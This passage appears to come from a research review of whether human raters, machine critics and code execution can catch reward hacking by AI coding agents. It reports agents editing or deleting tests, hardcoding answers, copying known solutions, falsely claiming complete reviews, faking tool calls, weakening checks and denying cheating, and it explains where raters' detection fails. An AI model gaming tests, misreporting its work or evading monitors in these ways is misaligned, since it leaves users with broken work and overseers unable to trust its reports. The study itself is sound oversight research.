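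The difficulty scale was based mainly on time. A score of 1 meant less than five minutes, 3 meant about 15 minutes, and 5 meant the run took more than an hour or required expertise the engineer lacked. The average was 2.5, so a typical run took between a few minutes and 15 minutes.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators independently read each run, including every screenshot, action and piece of displayed reasoning, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and made the final decision. The work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each run in the final dataset. Each reading therefore took at most 16 minutes on average, since the total includes the reviewers' time.

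These annotators were judging success, not gaming, but one of their rules would also catch some gaming. They marked a run as a failure if the agent gave an answer it had not obtained or checked in its environment, even if the answer was correct. Sun and colleagues also assembled a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Many of the failures in this set read like completed tasks, and the researchers write that these runs "briefly fooled even trained annotators".

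*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied much shorter records. A small language model solved programming-contest problems in at most three turns, producing 173,561 runs, and a larger model labelled most of them. To check the labels, an annotator from outside the research team read 305 runs, with written guidelines but without seeing the existing labels. The annotator used a language model to help interpret the code but made every final decision, and agreed with the existing labels on 97% of runs.

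*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for much bigger tasks. Its agents had up to three hours to set up a software project, fix a reported problem and write tests for the fix. Human annotators judged one submission for each of 489 problems and agreed with an AI reviewer 96.9% of the time.

### Reading only the runs that software flags

When gaming is rare, researchers usually use software to select which runs people read. In *EvilGenie*, three commercial coding agents each attempted 154 contest problems. The researchers then reviewed 27 cases by hand, and an automatic method had already flagged nearly all of them as possible gaming.

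Their review exposed weaknesses in the simpler methods. Fourteen solutions passed the tests visible to the agent but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were gaming, three were crude shortcuts such as returning zero for every large input, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The software that monitored the test files for changes found five runs in which an agent had deleted the test script. In all five, the agent had already passed the tests and was apparently tidying up, so the reviewers called the deletion undesirable but not gaming.

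Language-model judges did better. On clearly specified problems, two of the seven models tested matched the human verdict every time. But the reviewers only spot-checked the runs that nothing had flagged and assumed the rest were sound. An exploit that escaped every automatic method would have counted as honest work, and a judge that missed it would have been marked correct.

The MALT dataset from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. To find gaming, METR looked for suspicious scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and had language models sort some transcripts. People then read every suspected case and confirmed 103 examples of gaming that no one had asked the model to produce.

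Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 transcripts. METR presumed the other 8,229 were benign, and estimates from the reviewed runs that about 6% of those labels are wrong. That is roughly 490 transcripts, nearly five times the number of confirmed examples, so even a small error rate among unread runs can mean more missed cases than the readers found. Many of the 490 may show something other than gaming, because the labels also cover behaviours such as giving up early.

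### What experts disagree about

In the HackTrace audit, the annotator and the existing labels differed on nine runs. Five of these involved edits to the test file that made the tests invalid or changed their expected outputs, which the labelling model had labelled as gaming and the annotator had not. These edits are almost identical to the one in the date parser example, and the annotator sometimes let them pass despite having written guidelines and no time pressure. The files were short, so the annotator probably saw the edits but interpreted them differently.

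Faulty tests make it harder to decide what counts as gaming. One EvilGenie problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For one input, every positive whole number is a valid first number, but the test accepts only 20250126. An agent that hardcodes this number gives a correct answer but also games the test. The researchers counted such hardcoding as gaming but accept that it could reasonably be considered benign.

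Experts also find it easier to recognize that something is wrong than to identify the problem. The HackTrace annotator chose the same category as the existing label in only 78.5% of cases. The two often differed because hardcoding an answer looks much like treating one input as a special case. This matters little for preference training, since a rater only has to reject the run.

### Where the evidence is

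*BAITBENCH* planted a shortcut in each of three kinds of machine-learning task and asked seven agents to maximise a public test score. Two language-model judges agreed that 681 of the 1,258 runs were gamed, and cited evidence for each verdict. In the 409 cases where at least one judge considered the exploit visible in the submitted code, the cited lines typically made up less than 9% of the program. In the trajectories, the cited steps typically covered 31% of the run.

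The evidence was most spread out in the task where all 41 agreed cases depended on the trajectory. The correct labels in this task were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably score above 50%. An agent could still raise its public score by trying many models and keeping whichever happened to fit the public labels best. The gaming consisted of this repeated selection, and the cited steps typically covered 52% of the run.

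A rater who read 20 random steps of such a run would probably see several of the relevant ones, but each would look like normal experimentation. Reading more steps helps a rater find the date parser's test edit, but the coin-flip task requires noticing a pattern across many steps. These figures show where language models found evidence and don't measure how often a person would find it.

### What kappa measures

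Two readers who both call nearly every run honest will agree most of the time, even if they have barely looked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of runs on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_0 - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On the coin-flip task, one judge flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other flagged 21.0%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 72.2% of runs by chance, both flagging 2.5% and both passing 69.8%. They actually agreed on 86.4%, but correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of only (0.864 − 0.722)/(1 − 0.722), or about 0.51.

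The engineers who checked TRACE had a kappa of 0.78 on whether a run contained gaming and 0.82 on its type. The HackTrace audit had a kappa of 0.94. Guan and colleagues report 96.9% agreement, which is harder to interpret because it is not corrected for chance. No agent fully solved more than 13.5% of their end-to-end tasks, so someone who marked every submission as not fully solved, without reading any, would be right at least 86% of the time.

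### Why agreement is not detection

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for mistakes that readers share. Suppose 50 of 100 runs are gamed, and two pairs of readers review them without raising any false alarms. Anna and Ben both catch the 30 obvious exploits and miss the 20 subtle ones. Carla and Dev each catch 40 exploits, and Carla's misses are unrelated to Dev's.

| Pair | Each reader detects | Runs on which they agree | Kappa | Detected by at least one |
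|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 60% | 100% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Carla and Dev | 80% | 84% | 0.67 | 96% |

Anna and Ben agree perfectly, but they are much worse at finding gaming than the other pair. A developer who chose annotators for their agreement would hire them, even though Ben's opinion would never add anything to Anna's.

A small human check in BAITBENCH suggests that language-model judges may share mistakes. People labelled 31 runs, chosen mainly for their difficulty. In 23 of these, the two judges agreed and everyone gave a clear verdict, but the human disagreed with both judges in five of the 23. Either the judges made the same mistake five times or the human was sometimes wrong, and we can't tell which from the judges' agreement.

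Machine assistance can also raise agreement without improving detection. A language model helped the HackTrace annotator read code that another language model had already labelled. If both models made the same mistake about a piece of code, the annotator could easily have accepted it, and the audit would have recorded the wrong label as confirmed.

Synthetic examples have a similar effect. The agent that wrote the TRACE trajectories worked from descriptions of particular exploits, so its examples are likely to be more typical than real cases. Before any engineer saw a trajectory, automatic checks tested whether its exploit was detectable. The engineers then rejected about 19% of what remained, and more in subjective categories such as needlessly complex code. This filtering probably removed some of the hardest cases. The engineers' labels became the answer key, so an exploit that all three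 missed would count as honest work.

Measuring how often raters catch specification gaming requires runs where separate evidence shows whether the agent gamed the task. BAITBENCH comes close, because its researchers planted the shortcuts and could compare each agent's public score with its score on hidden data. But the runs its human readers labelled were too few and too atypical to give a detection rate.

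### Informed experts probably do well on known exploits

Despite these doubts, the results are encouraging. The TRACE engineers agreed far more often than chance would explain. When they agreed that a run was gamed, they had most likely both seen a real exploit, since two readers are unlikely to imagine the same one independently. Two readers with the same blind spot can still both miss an exploit.

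The HackTrace audit also gives a rough estimate of the detection rate. The annotator flagged 158 of the 165 runs in the sample labelled as gamed (96%) and two of the 140 labelled as sound. If the existing labels are correct, this detection rate is far above the threshold of 44% to 50% from the theory section. Careful readers' detection rate could fall by a third on longer runs and training would still discourage gaming, provided the rate stayed above the threshold for each kind of exploit.

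Experts can also find exploits that are not on their list. METR's reviewers started with a set of expected behaviours and added new labels as they read, including one for hardcoded solutions and one for answers found by brute force. But reviewers can only label an exploit if it seems odd to them, and training favours exploits that seem normal.

Most of this evidence comes from runs shorter than the 150-step date parser run, and from readers who, unlike ordinary preference raters, were looking for faults. A list of known exploits would cost almost nothing to provide, but paying raters for the time to use it would be expensive.

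### What an hour per run would cost

An hour per run would be enough for all but the hardest level on Deshpande and colleagues' difficulty scale, and it is only slightly more than the total that Sun and colleagues spent. For 100,000 training runs, at the $20 an hour that the TRACE engineers earned and 2,000 working hours a year, the cost would be:

| Time per run | Total hours | Working years | Wages |
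|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, one reader | 25,000 | 12.5 | $0.5 million |
| 47 minutes, as in OSReward | 78,500 | 39 | $1.6 million |
| One hour, one reader | 100,000 | 50 | $2 million |
| One hour each, three readers | 300,000 | 150 | $6 million |

The figure of 100,000 is realistic, since Sun and colleagues wanted about that many labelled examples to train a reward model. They concluded that they could not afford human annotation on an academic budget, so they used language-model judges and kept only the runs on which strong judges agreed. This filter does not remove mistakes that all the judges make. Jiang and colleagues' annotator read fewer than 0.2% of their runs.

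A large AI company could probably afford $2 million, or even the $10 million that specialists at $100 an hour would cost. The delay may be a bigger obstacle, because a hundred full-time experts would need six months to spend an hour on each of 100,000 runs. The Atari experiments showed that labels work best when they describe the agent's current behavior, and an agent in training would change many times before the experts finished.

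Expert annotators would also spend most of their time reading runs that contain no gaming. EvilGenie cites an earlier METR evaluation that found gaming in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5, or about one in 44. At that rate, an expert who never missed an exploit would need an average of about 11 hours to find one at 15 minutes per run, or 44 hours at an hour per run.

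## How often agents misreport their work, and whether reports sway raters

Few developers can pay an expert to spend an hour on every run. A rater with ten minutes will probably read the agent's final report and glance at the last test output, so it matters how often the report is true. It also matters whether a false report changes the rating, but that is harder to determine.

### Reviews that skipped files

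Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five reviewing jobs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The agents had to plan work from a software team's backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The files for each job fit within every model's context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), so an agent could have read them all. The prompt also asked agents to report how they had scoped the review, so they could easily have mentioned anything they had skipped.

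Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that one model refused three of the jobs, leaving 1,140 runs. The researchers judged each run in two steps:

1. Software searched the tool outputs for lines of text that occur in only one of the files. One such line was enough for the file to count as touched, even if the agent saw nothing else in it.
2. A language model compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of untouched files. If the agent had skipped files, the judge decided whether it had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or explicitly claimed a complete review.

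The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each job and recorded which lines an agent would need to read to find them.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% | 58% |

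Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the report was misleading, by omission or by an explicit false claim. The share of misleading reports among those runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made that claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 54. A suspicious rater can at least check an explicit claim against the tool calls.

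Raters have reason to doubt an agent that claims to have reviewed every file, because at least 53% of such claims were false. There were 409 false claims, and at most 366 runs in which the claim could have been true. Even a true claim may not reflect a thorough review, since agents read less than half of the lines in 18% of the runs in which they touched every file.

The first step of the judging is hard to dispute, and its generous definition of "touched" favours the agents. But the jobs were designed to produce overclaiming. The researchers developed them mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, and made the file collections large and interconnected because simpler ones did not reliably produce it. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews, and agents may well overclaim less in ordinary work.

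### What the false claims hid

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. They missed more because they had not read the relevant lines. Across all runs, agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 2% of the others.

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot in any run. A rater who scored reviews by the number of defects found would therefore rank the honest ones last, as with the honest date parser.

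Splitting work among subagents did not make the reports more accurate. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra copies of an agent that each take on part of a job. Requiring them raised the share of runs that touched every file. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading. This may be because the main agent repeats what its subagents tell it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

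After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and their reports were misleading in 94% of incomplete runs. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the training, but the training clearly didn't generalise to admitting that the models hadn't read a file.

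### Real coding sessions

Agents appear to misreport their work much less often in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research lab Transluce. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the lab's own work. A language model searched each transcript for "overselling", which covers declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing errors.

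In one session, an agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It could not get one to pass, so it deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned the deletion and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then told the user that the integration tests were converted, marking this with a green tick, and that it had converted 16 tests in the relevant file. Even if that count was right, the tick was misleading.

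Zhang counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public SWE-chat sessions (about 86 of 4,788) but only 0.1% of Transluce's own 3,627. The headline figure of about 2% therefore applies to the SWE-chat sessions, and the rate across both collections is about 1.1%. The data can't show which models oversell most, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

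A further 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions contained severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakened the checks on its work without permission. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes.

Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports in 55% of all their runs, while Zhang found severe overselling in only about 2% of public sessions, mainly because they counted different things. An agent that skipped one file but claimed to have read them all would count in the first study but would seldom qualify as severe in the second. The tasks also differed, since real sessions presumably include many small jobs that the agent simply finishes. Smyth and colleagues also had an exact list of unread files, while Zhang's judge had to detect each discrepancy from a transcript, under instructions written to avoid false accusations of severe misconduct.

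Preference training probably falls between the two. Developers want tasks hard enough for the agent to learn from, so the agent will often have failures to disclose, but many of those tasks will be less tedious than reading a whole repository.

### Personal assistants, and agents asked directly

Agents that run errands also make false claims. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested assistants in a simulated world of shops, restaurants and acquaintances. They counted a claim as false or unsourced if the assistant told the user, without basis, that something had happened or was true. Reporting an order it never placed would count, as would attributing one person's details to another.

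Eight tasks, with three runs each, tested whether agents made false claims about their work. Three models with minimal instructions did so in 16 of 67 runs (24%). OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, did so in four of 23 runs, and Fo, a commercial assistant, in none of 20. The researchers work for the company that makes Fo. Even with no false claims in 20 runs, Fo's true rate could be as high as 14%. The tasks were designed to trap agents, so 24% is not the rate to expect on everyday tasks.

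An accurate report can also describe bad work. In some shopping tasks, a model spent more than the user's limit and then reported the overspend. A rater can easily penalise that because the agent has provided the evidence.

Raters who ask an agent whether it cheated may not get an honest answer. The UK's AI Security Institute asked five models whether they had cheated on hacking exercises, and most would not admit it, Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Reading the models' reasoning did not expose every case either, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026).

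A rater who distrusts an agent's report can check the trajectory, but in rare cases the trajectory may also be false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Some expected a scorer to read their trajectories and experimented with tampering. METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A display for raters should therefore use logs that the agent cannot write to.

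### How common gaming is now

A false report does the most damage when it hides gaming. In recent measurements, agents gamed the task in anywhere from under 1% to about 80% of runs, depending on the model and task.

The best recent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. Its gaming test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from a Ukrainian news site, InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic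 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

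These differences in cheating rates would greatly change a rater's job. If raters caught 60% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, 91% of their flags would be right at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, but fewer than 5% would be right at GPT-6.2 Astra's. At Astra's rate, an expert who missed nothing and spent 15 minutes on each run would read for about 31 hours to find one case.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested models on new programming problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the underlying storage of Git, which records that history, and finally the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where the answer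 could be found. The finding suggests that raters most need to watch for cheating on hard tasks.

Rogero collects some of the highest gaming rates from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of a coding test called MirrorCode in about 80% of its attempts. Cursor, which makes programming software, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known benchmark. In 63% of the successful runs, the auditor judged that the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The only evidence of gaming in those runs is in the trajectory, so a rater who read only the final code would see a correct repair.

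Telling agents not to cheat may achieve little. In a 2025 METR test, a model gamed 80% of its runs with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Evidence on whether stronger models game more is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models, while the SpecBench benchmark found the opposite. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 older models and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. The five models the UK institute tested attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate was 1.1% a few months later, but the tests were too different for the drop to show rapid progress.

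A small change in the situation can also matter more than the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Raters could therefore see long stretches of honest runs followed by a cluster of gamed ones, which they may miss if their alertness fades between visible failures.

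User complaints can't supply the missing base rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts, of which a language model classified only 45 as test tampering. The low count could mean that agents rarely tamper with tests or that users rarely notice when they do.

The model tests above all used finished models. Preference raters judge models still in training, which may game more than the released versions.

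### Whether the report changes the rating

The overclaiming rates show that agents' reports are often wrong. Software and language models compared the reports with the evidence, without human raters, so the rates don't measure whether false reports sway raters. This matters because a false report would not harm training if raters ignored it.

If raters rely on an agent's report, it could help a gamed run in two ways. It could make the rater less likely to look for the exploit, which lowers d in the formula from the theory section, and it could make the run more attractive to a rater who misses the exploit, which raises q. Suppose that with a plain report raters detect 40% of exploits and, when they miss one, prefer the gamed run 70% of the time. The gamed run then wins 42% of its comparisons with honest runs. If a confident report lowers detection to 25% and raises the preference to 90%,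 the gamed run wins 68%, so training would reinforce the exploit instead of discouraging it.

An honest report has the opposite effect. If raters catch 30% of undisclosed exploits and all disclosed ones, and q is 0.9, gamed runs win 63% of comparisons when the agent doesn't disclose the exploit and none when it does. Training would then favour concealment. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain their results, since raters may score a report that admits partial coverage below one that claims to be complete, but they did not test this.

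The evidence that raters respond this way is indirect. Smyth and colleagues cite Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), who found that assertive wording can make an answer seem more factual to people without making it so. This is good reason to expect confident reports to sway raters, but someone rating an agent's run can often check the claims against a record, which a reader of a single answer usually cannot do.

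Some of the user studies come closer to measuring whether reports sway raters. In the browser-agent study, green ticks based on the agent's own account made people more confident in their mistakes but no worse at catching errors, though with only 12 participants the study could easily have missed an effect on their verdicts. The false log entry about the shopping cart clearly misled one participant, but one case can't show how often this happens. In the experiment on permission requests, people caught fewer forbidden requests when they saw a short description instead of the full log. The effect may be smaller for raters who could open the full log but don't.

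Some AI reviewers accepted a misleading code comment even though they could read the code, so a written claim can mislead a reviewer who has access to the work itself. These reviewers were language models, and human raters may respond differently.

Acceptance rates for pull requests with inaccurate descriptions would be hard to interpret. A maintainer who accepts one may have believed the description, or read the code and approved of it anyway, or looked at neither. Inaccurate descriptions may also be more common on large or difficult changes, which maintainers treat differently regardless of how they are described.

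A cleaner test would keep the work fixed and change only the report. For example, all raters could review the same date-parser run, in which the agent left out time-zone offsets. One group would also see the honest report, which states that offsets still fail. A second would see the report that mentions only the two repaired formats, and a third would see no report. Assigning raters to these groups at random would isolate the effect of the report.

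The third group is important because a gap between the first two would not by itself show bias. Raters who learn from the honest report that offsets fail are right to mark the run down. But if raters approved the run more often with the misleading report than with no report, the misleading report would be raising approval above what the work earned. About 175 independent ratings per group would usually detect a difference between 45% and 60% approval. At 15 minutes a rating and $20 an hour, the experiment would cost less than $3,000 in wages.

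## Whether machine critics and running the code help raters

Besides relying on the agent's report and their own reading, raters can have a second model point out faults, or they can run the code themselves. Either could help raters catch enough gaming for training to discourage it, if it works on the exploits they would otherwise miss.

### CriticGPT

In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the idea to code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote parts of a program and explain what was wrong with each. They tested it on programs with known bugs:

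1. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
3. Other contractors and several models reviewed the code without seeing the description.
4. Contractors who had the description judged whether each review mentioned the bug.

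CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program. The researchers think they caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know certain libraries or the bugs were hard. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since ChatGPT's answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (words or parts of words).

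In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. On bugs that earlier raters had caught in normal work, judges preferred these assisted reviews to those contractors wrote unaided 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to the unaided ones 62.8% of the time, so adding a human did not make judges favor the reviews more often. Assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer invented problems.

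Critics that made more comments caught more bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate reviews and giving a bonus for each extra comment, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training labels. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that raters sometimes gave wrong labels after seeing invented problems.

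CriticGPT was also run on real training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some raters may simply have believed it.

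### When raters had to choose between two programs

Most of the study measured the quality of reviews. In one smaller experiment, closer to preference rating, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

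McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was outmatched because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find solutions that people struggled to tell apart, while the critic made one attempt at each. Reinforcement learning creates a similar mismatch because an agent makes many attempts. A critic that performs well on ordinary bugs may therefore do worse on exploits that have survived training. But the experiment used an early critic, and a stronger one might have helped.

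### Critics that can open the repository

OpenAI's later reviewer can search a whole code repository and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that GPT-5 with these abilities caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5 with only the changed lines. They then trained the reviewer to make fewer false alarms, even at the cost of missing some bugs, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They value a comment at

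$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

Here p is the chance that the comment is right, S is the saving if it is right, V is the effort of checking it, and F is the damage done by a false alarm.

Suppose that catching an exploit is worth 60 minutes of a rater's time, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A critic that flags 60% of gamed runs and 10% of sound ones would easily meet this standard at Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, fewer than 5% of the critic's flags would be right, so it would waste more time than it saved.

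Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automatic checks they use in training, since no person has to read them. A critic for human raters needs a compromise on false alarms, because its comments affect training but a person has to check each one.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's Codex agent had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to an edit, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. An edit suggests that a comment was useful, but these figures don't show how many faults the reviewer missed. Raters may also find comments hard to judge, because the code is nearly always unfamiliar to them. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to assess comments on code they did not maintain. Even with familiar code, Trębacz had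 sometimes thought a comment was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right.

*Counsel* (2026) applies language-model critics to agents' trajectories. The critics decide whether individual steps contain an error and explain why, and human annotators assess their output. These assessments can show which critics are reliable, but no published experiment appears to have measured whether a critic helps raters notice gaming in a long trajectory.

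### Letting voters run the program

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, built a public website where people could request a program, try two anonymous models' versions and vote for the better one. To check the votes, two experienced programmers independently reviewed 470 of the comparisons, running every program and taking up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the voters.

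This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that running the code improved the votes, because no group voted without running it. The experts also ran the same programs, so everyone could have missed a fault that didn't show when the program ran. In 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, people interacted with the program for 30 seconds or less. That may be enough to spot a broken web page or game, but there is much less to see in a date parser.

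Zhuo and colleagues also asked 15 language models to predict the votes, with and without the programs' output. Seeing the output made 13 of them more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, with three possible answers including a tie. Some of this gain may have come from the models having the same evidence as the voters, which could help them predict the votes even when the votes were wrong.

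Running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tries. Everyone notices a crash on startup, but the hardcoded date parser gives the right answers for the two offset strings in the tests. If 2% of dates in ordinary use have a time-zone offset, a rater who tries 20 ordinary dates has a 33% chance of including one. A rater who deliberately enters a new offset exposes the fault on the first try, if they know the correct answer.

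### Model annotators that preferred wrong code

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) compared annotation with and without running code. The annotators in their coding experiments were language models, not people. For each of 310 difficult programming problems, the models chose between a correct solution from an existing dataset and a failing one written by GPT-4.

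Without running the code, the models picked the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. When the researchers added a tool that could write and run its own tests, one model improved from 31% to 71% and another from 38% to 72%. Training on the choices made with the tool would have discouraged wrong code instead of reinforcing it.

People might benefit less from running the code than models did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the models may have favoured GPT-4's solutions because these resembled the models' own writing, and human raters may not share that bias. The failing solutions also contained ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to game a test. Running code did not always help the models. On simple coding tasks, where the best annotators were already right more than 97% of the time, adding the tool reduced accuracy by up to 9%.

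### What each aid would reveal about the date parser

The three dishonest versions of the date parser leave different evidence, so no single aid is equally good at exposing them all:

| Aid | Test edit | Hardcoded output | Silent task substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted changes to test files | Shows the two altered values | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
| All the original tests, run again | Two fail | All 40 pass | Two fail |
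| New dates with offsets | Gives wrong results | Gives wrong results | Gives wrong results |
| Critic's comment | Possible if the critic sees the test files | Possible from the parser's code | Possible if the critic compares the code with the request |

Highlighting the changed tests brings step 97 to the rater's attention, but the rater still has to work out whether the new values are wrong.

Rerunning the original tests requires no such judgement. But only the hardcoded version would pass all 40 tests. If raters had no other aid, they would tend to prefer that version, and training would shift the agent from editing tests to hardcoding answers.

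Testing the code on new dates with offsets exposes the missing feature in all three dishonest runs. The honest partial repair also fails these tests, so a rater can't tell from the failures which agent gamed the task. But the tests lower q from 0.9 to about 0.5, which removes the gamed runs' main advantage, so raters no longer need to notice gaming to avoid rewarding it. The honest agent may even gain an advantage because its report correctly predicted the failure.

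Software could generate these dates because the maintainer's request names the three formats. An unwritten requirement would be harder to test. The new dates should also vary, or training might favour an agent that hardcodes the most common offsets.

A critic could point to the special cases in the parser. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, so an omission is harder to flag because there may be no passage to quote. OpenAI also said that it designed the critic for errors in one place, not errors spread across an answer. A critic could catch the silent substitution by reading the agent's decision at step 27, but only if it had the full trajectory.

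The trajectory matters even more when the code is correct, as in the runs Cursor audited where the agent had looked up a known solution. Testing the code on new inputs would not expose the lookup, and there might be no changed tests to highlight.

### Whether raters defer to the critic

A critic can also make raters less careful. Trębacz said people at OpenAI were starting to rely on the automated reviewer and might assume that code it approved was safe. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", but also report that fewer accepted changes have needed later bug fixes.

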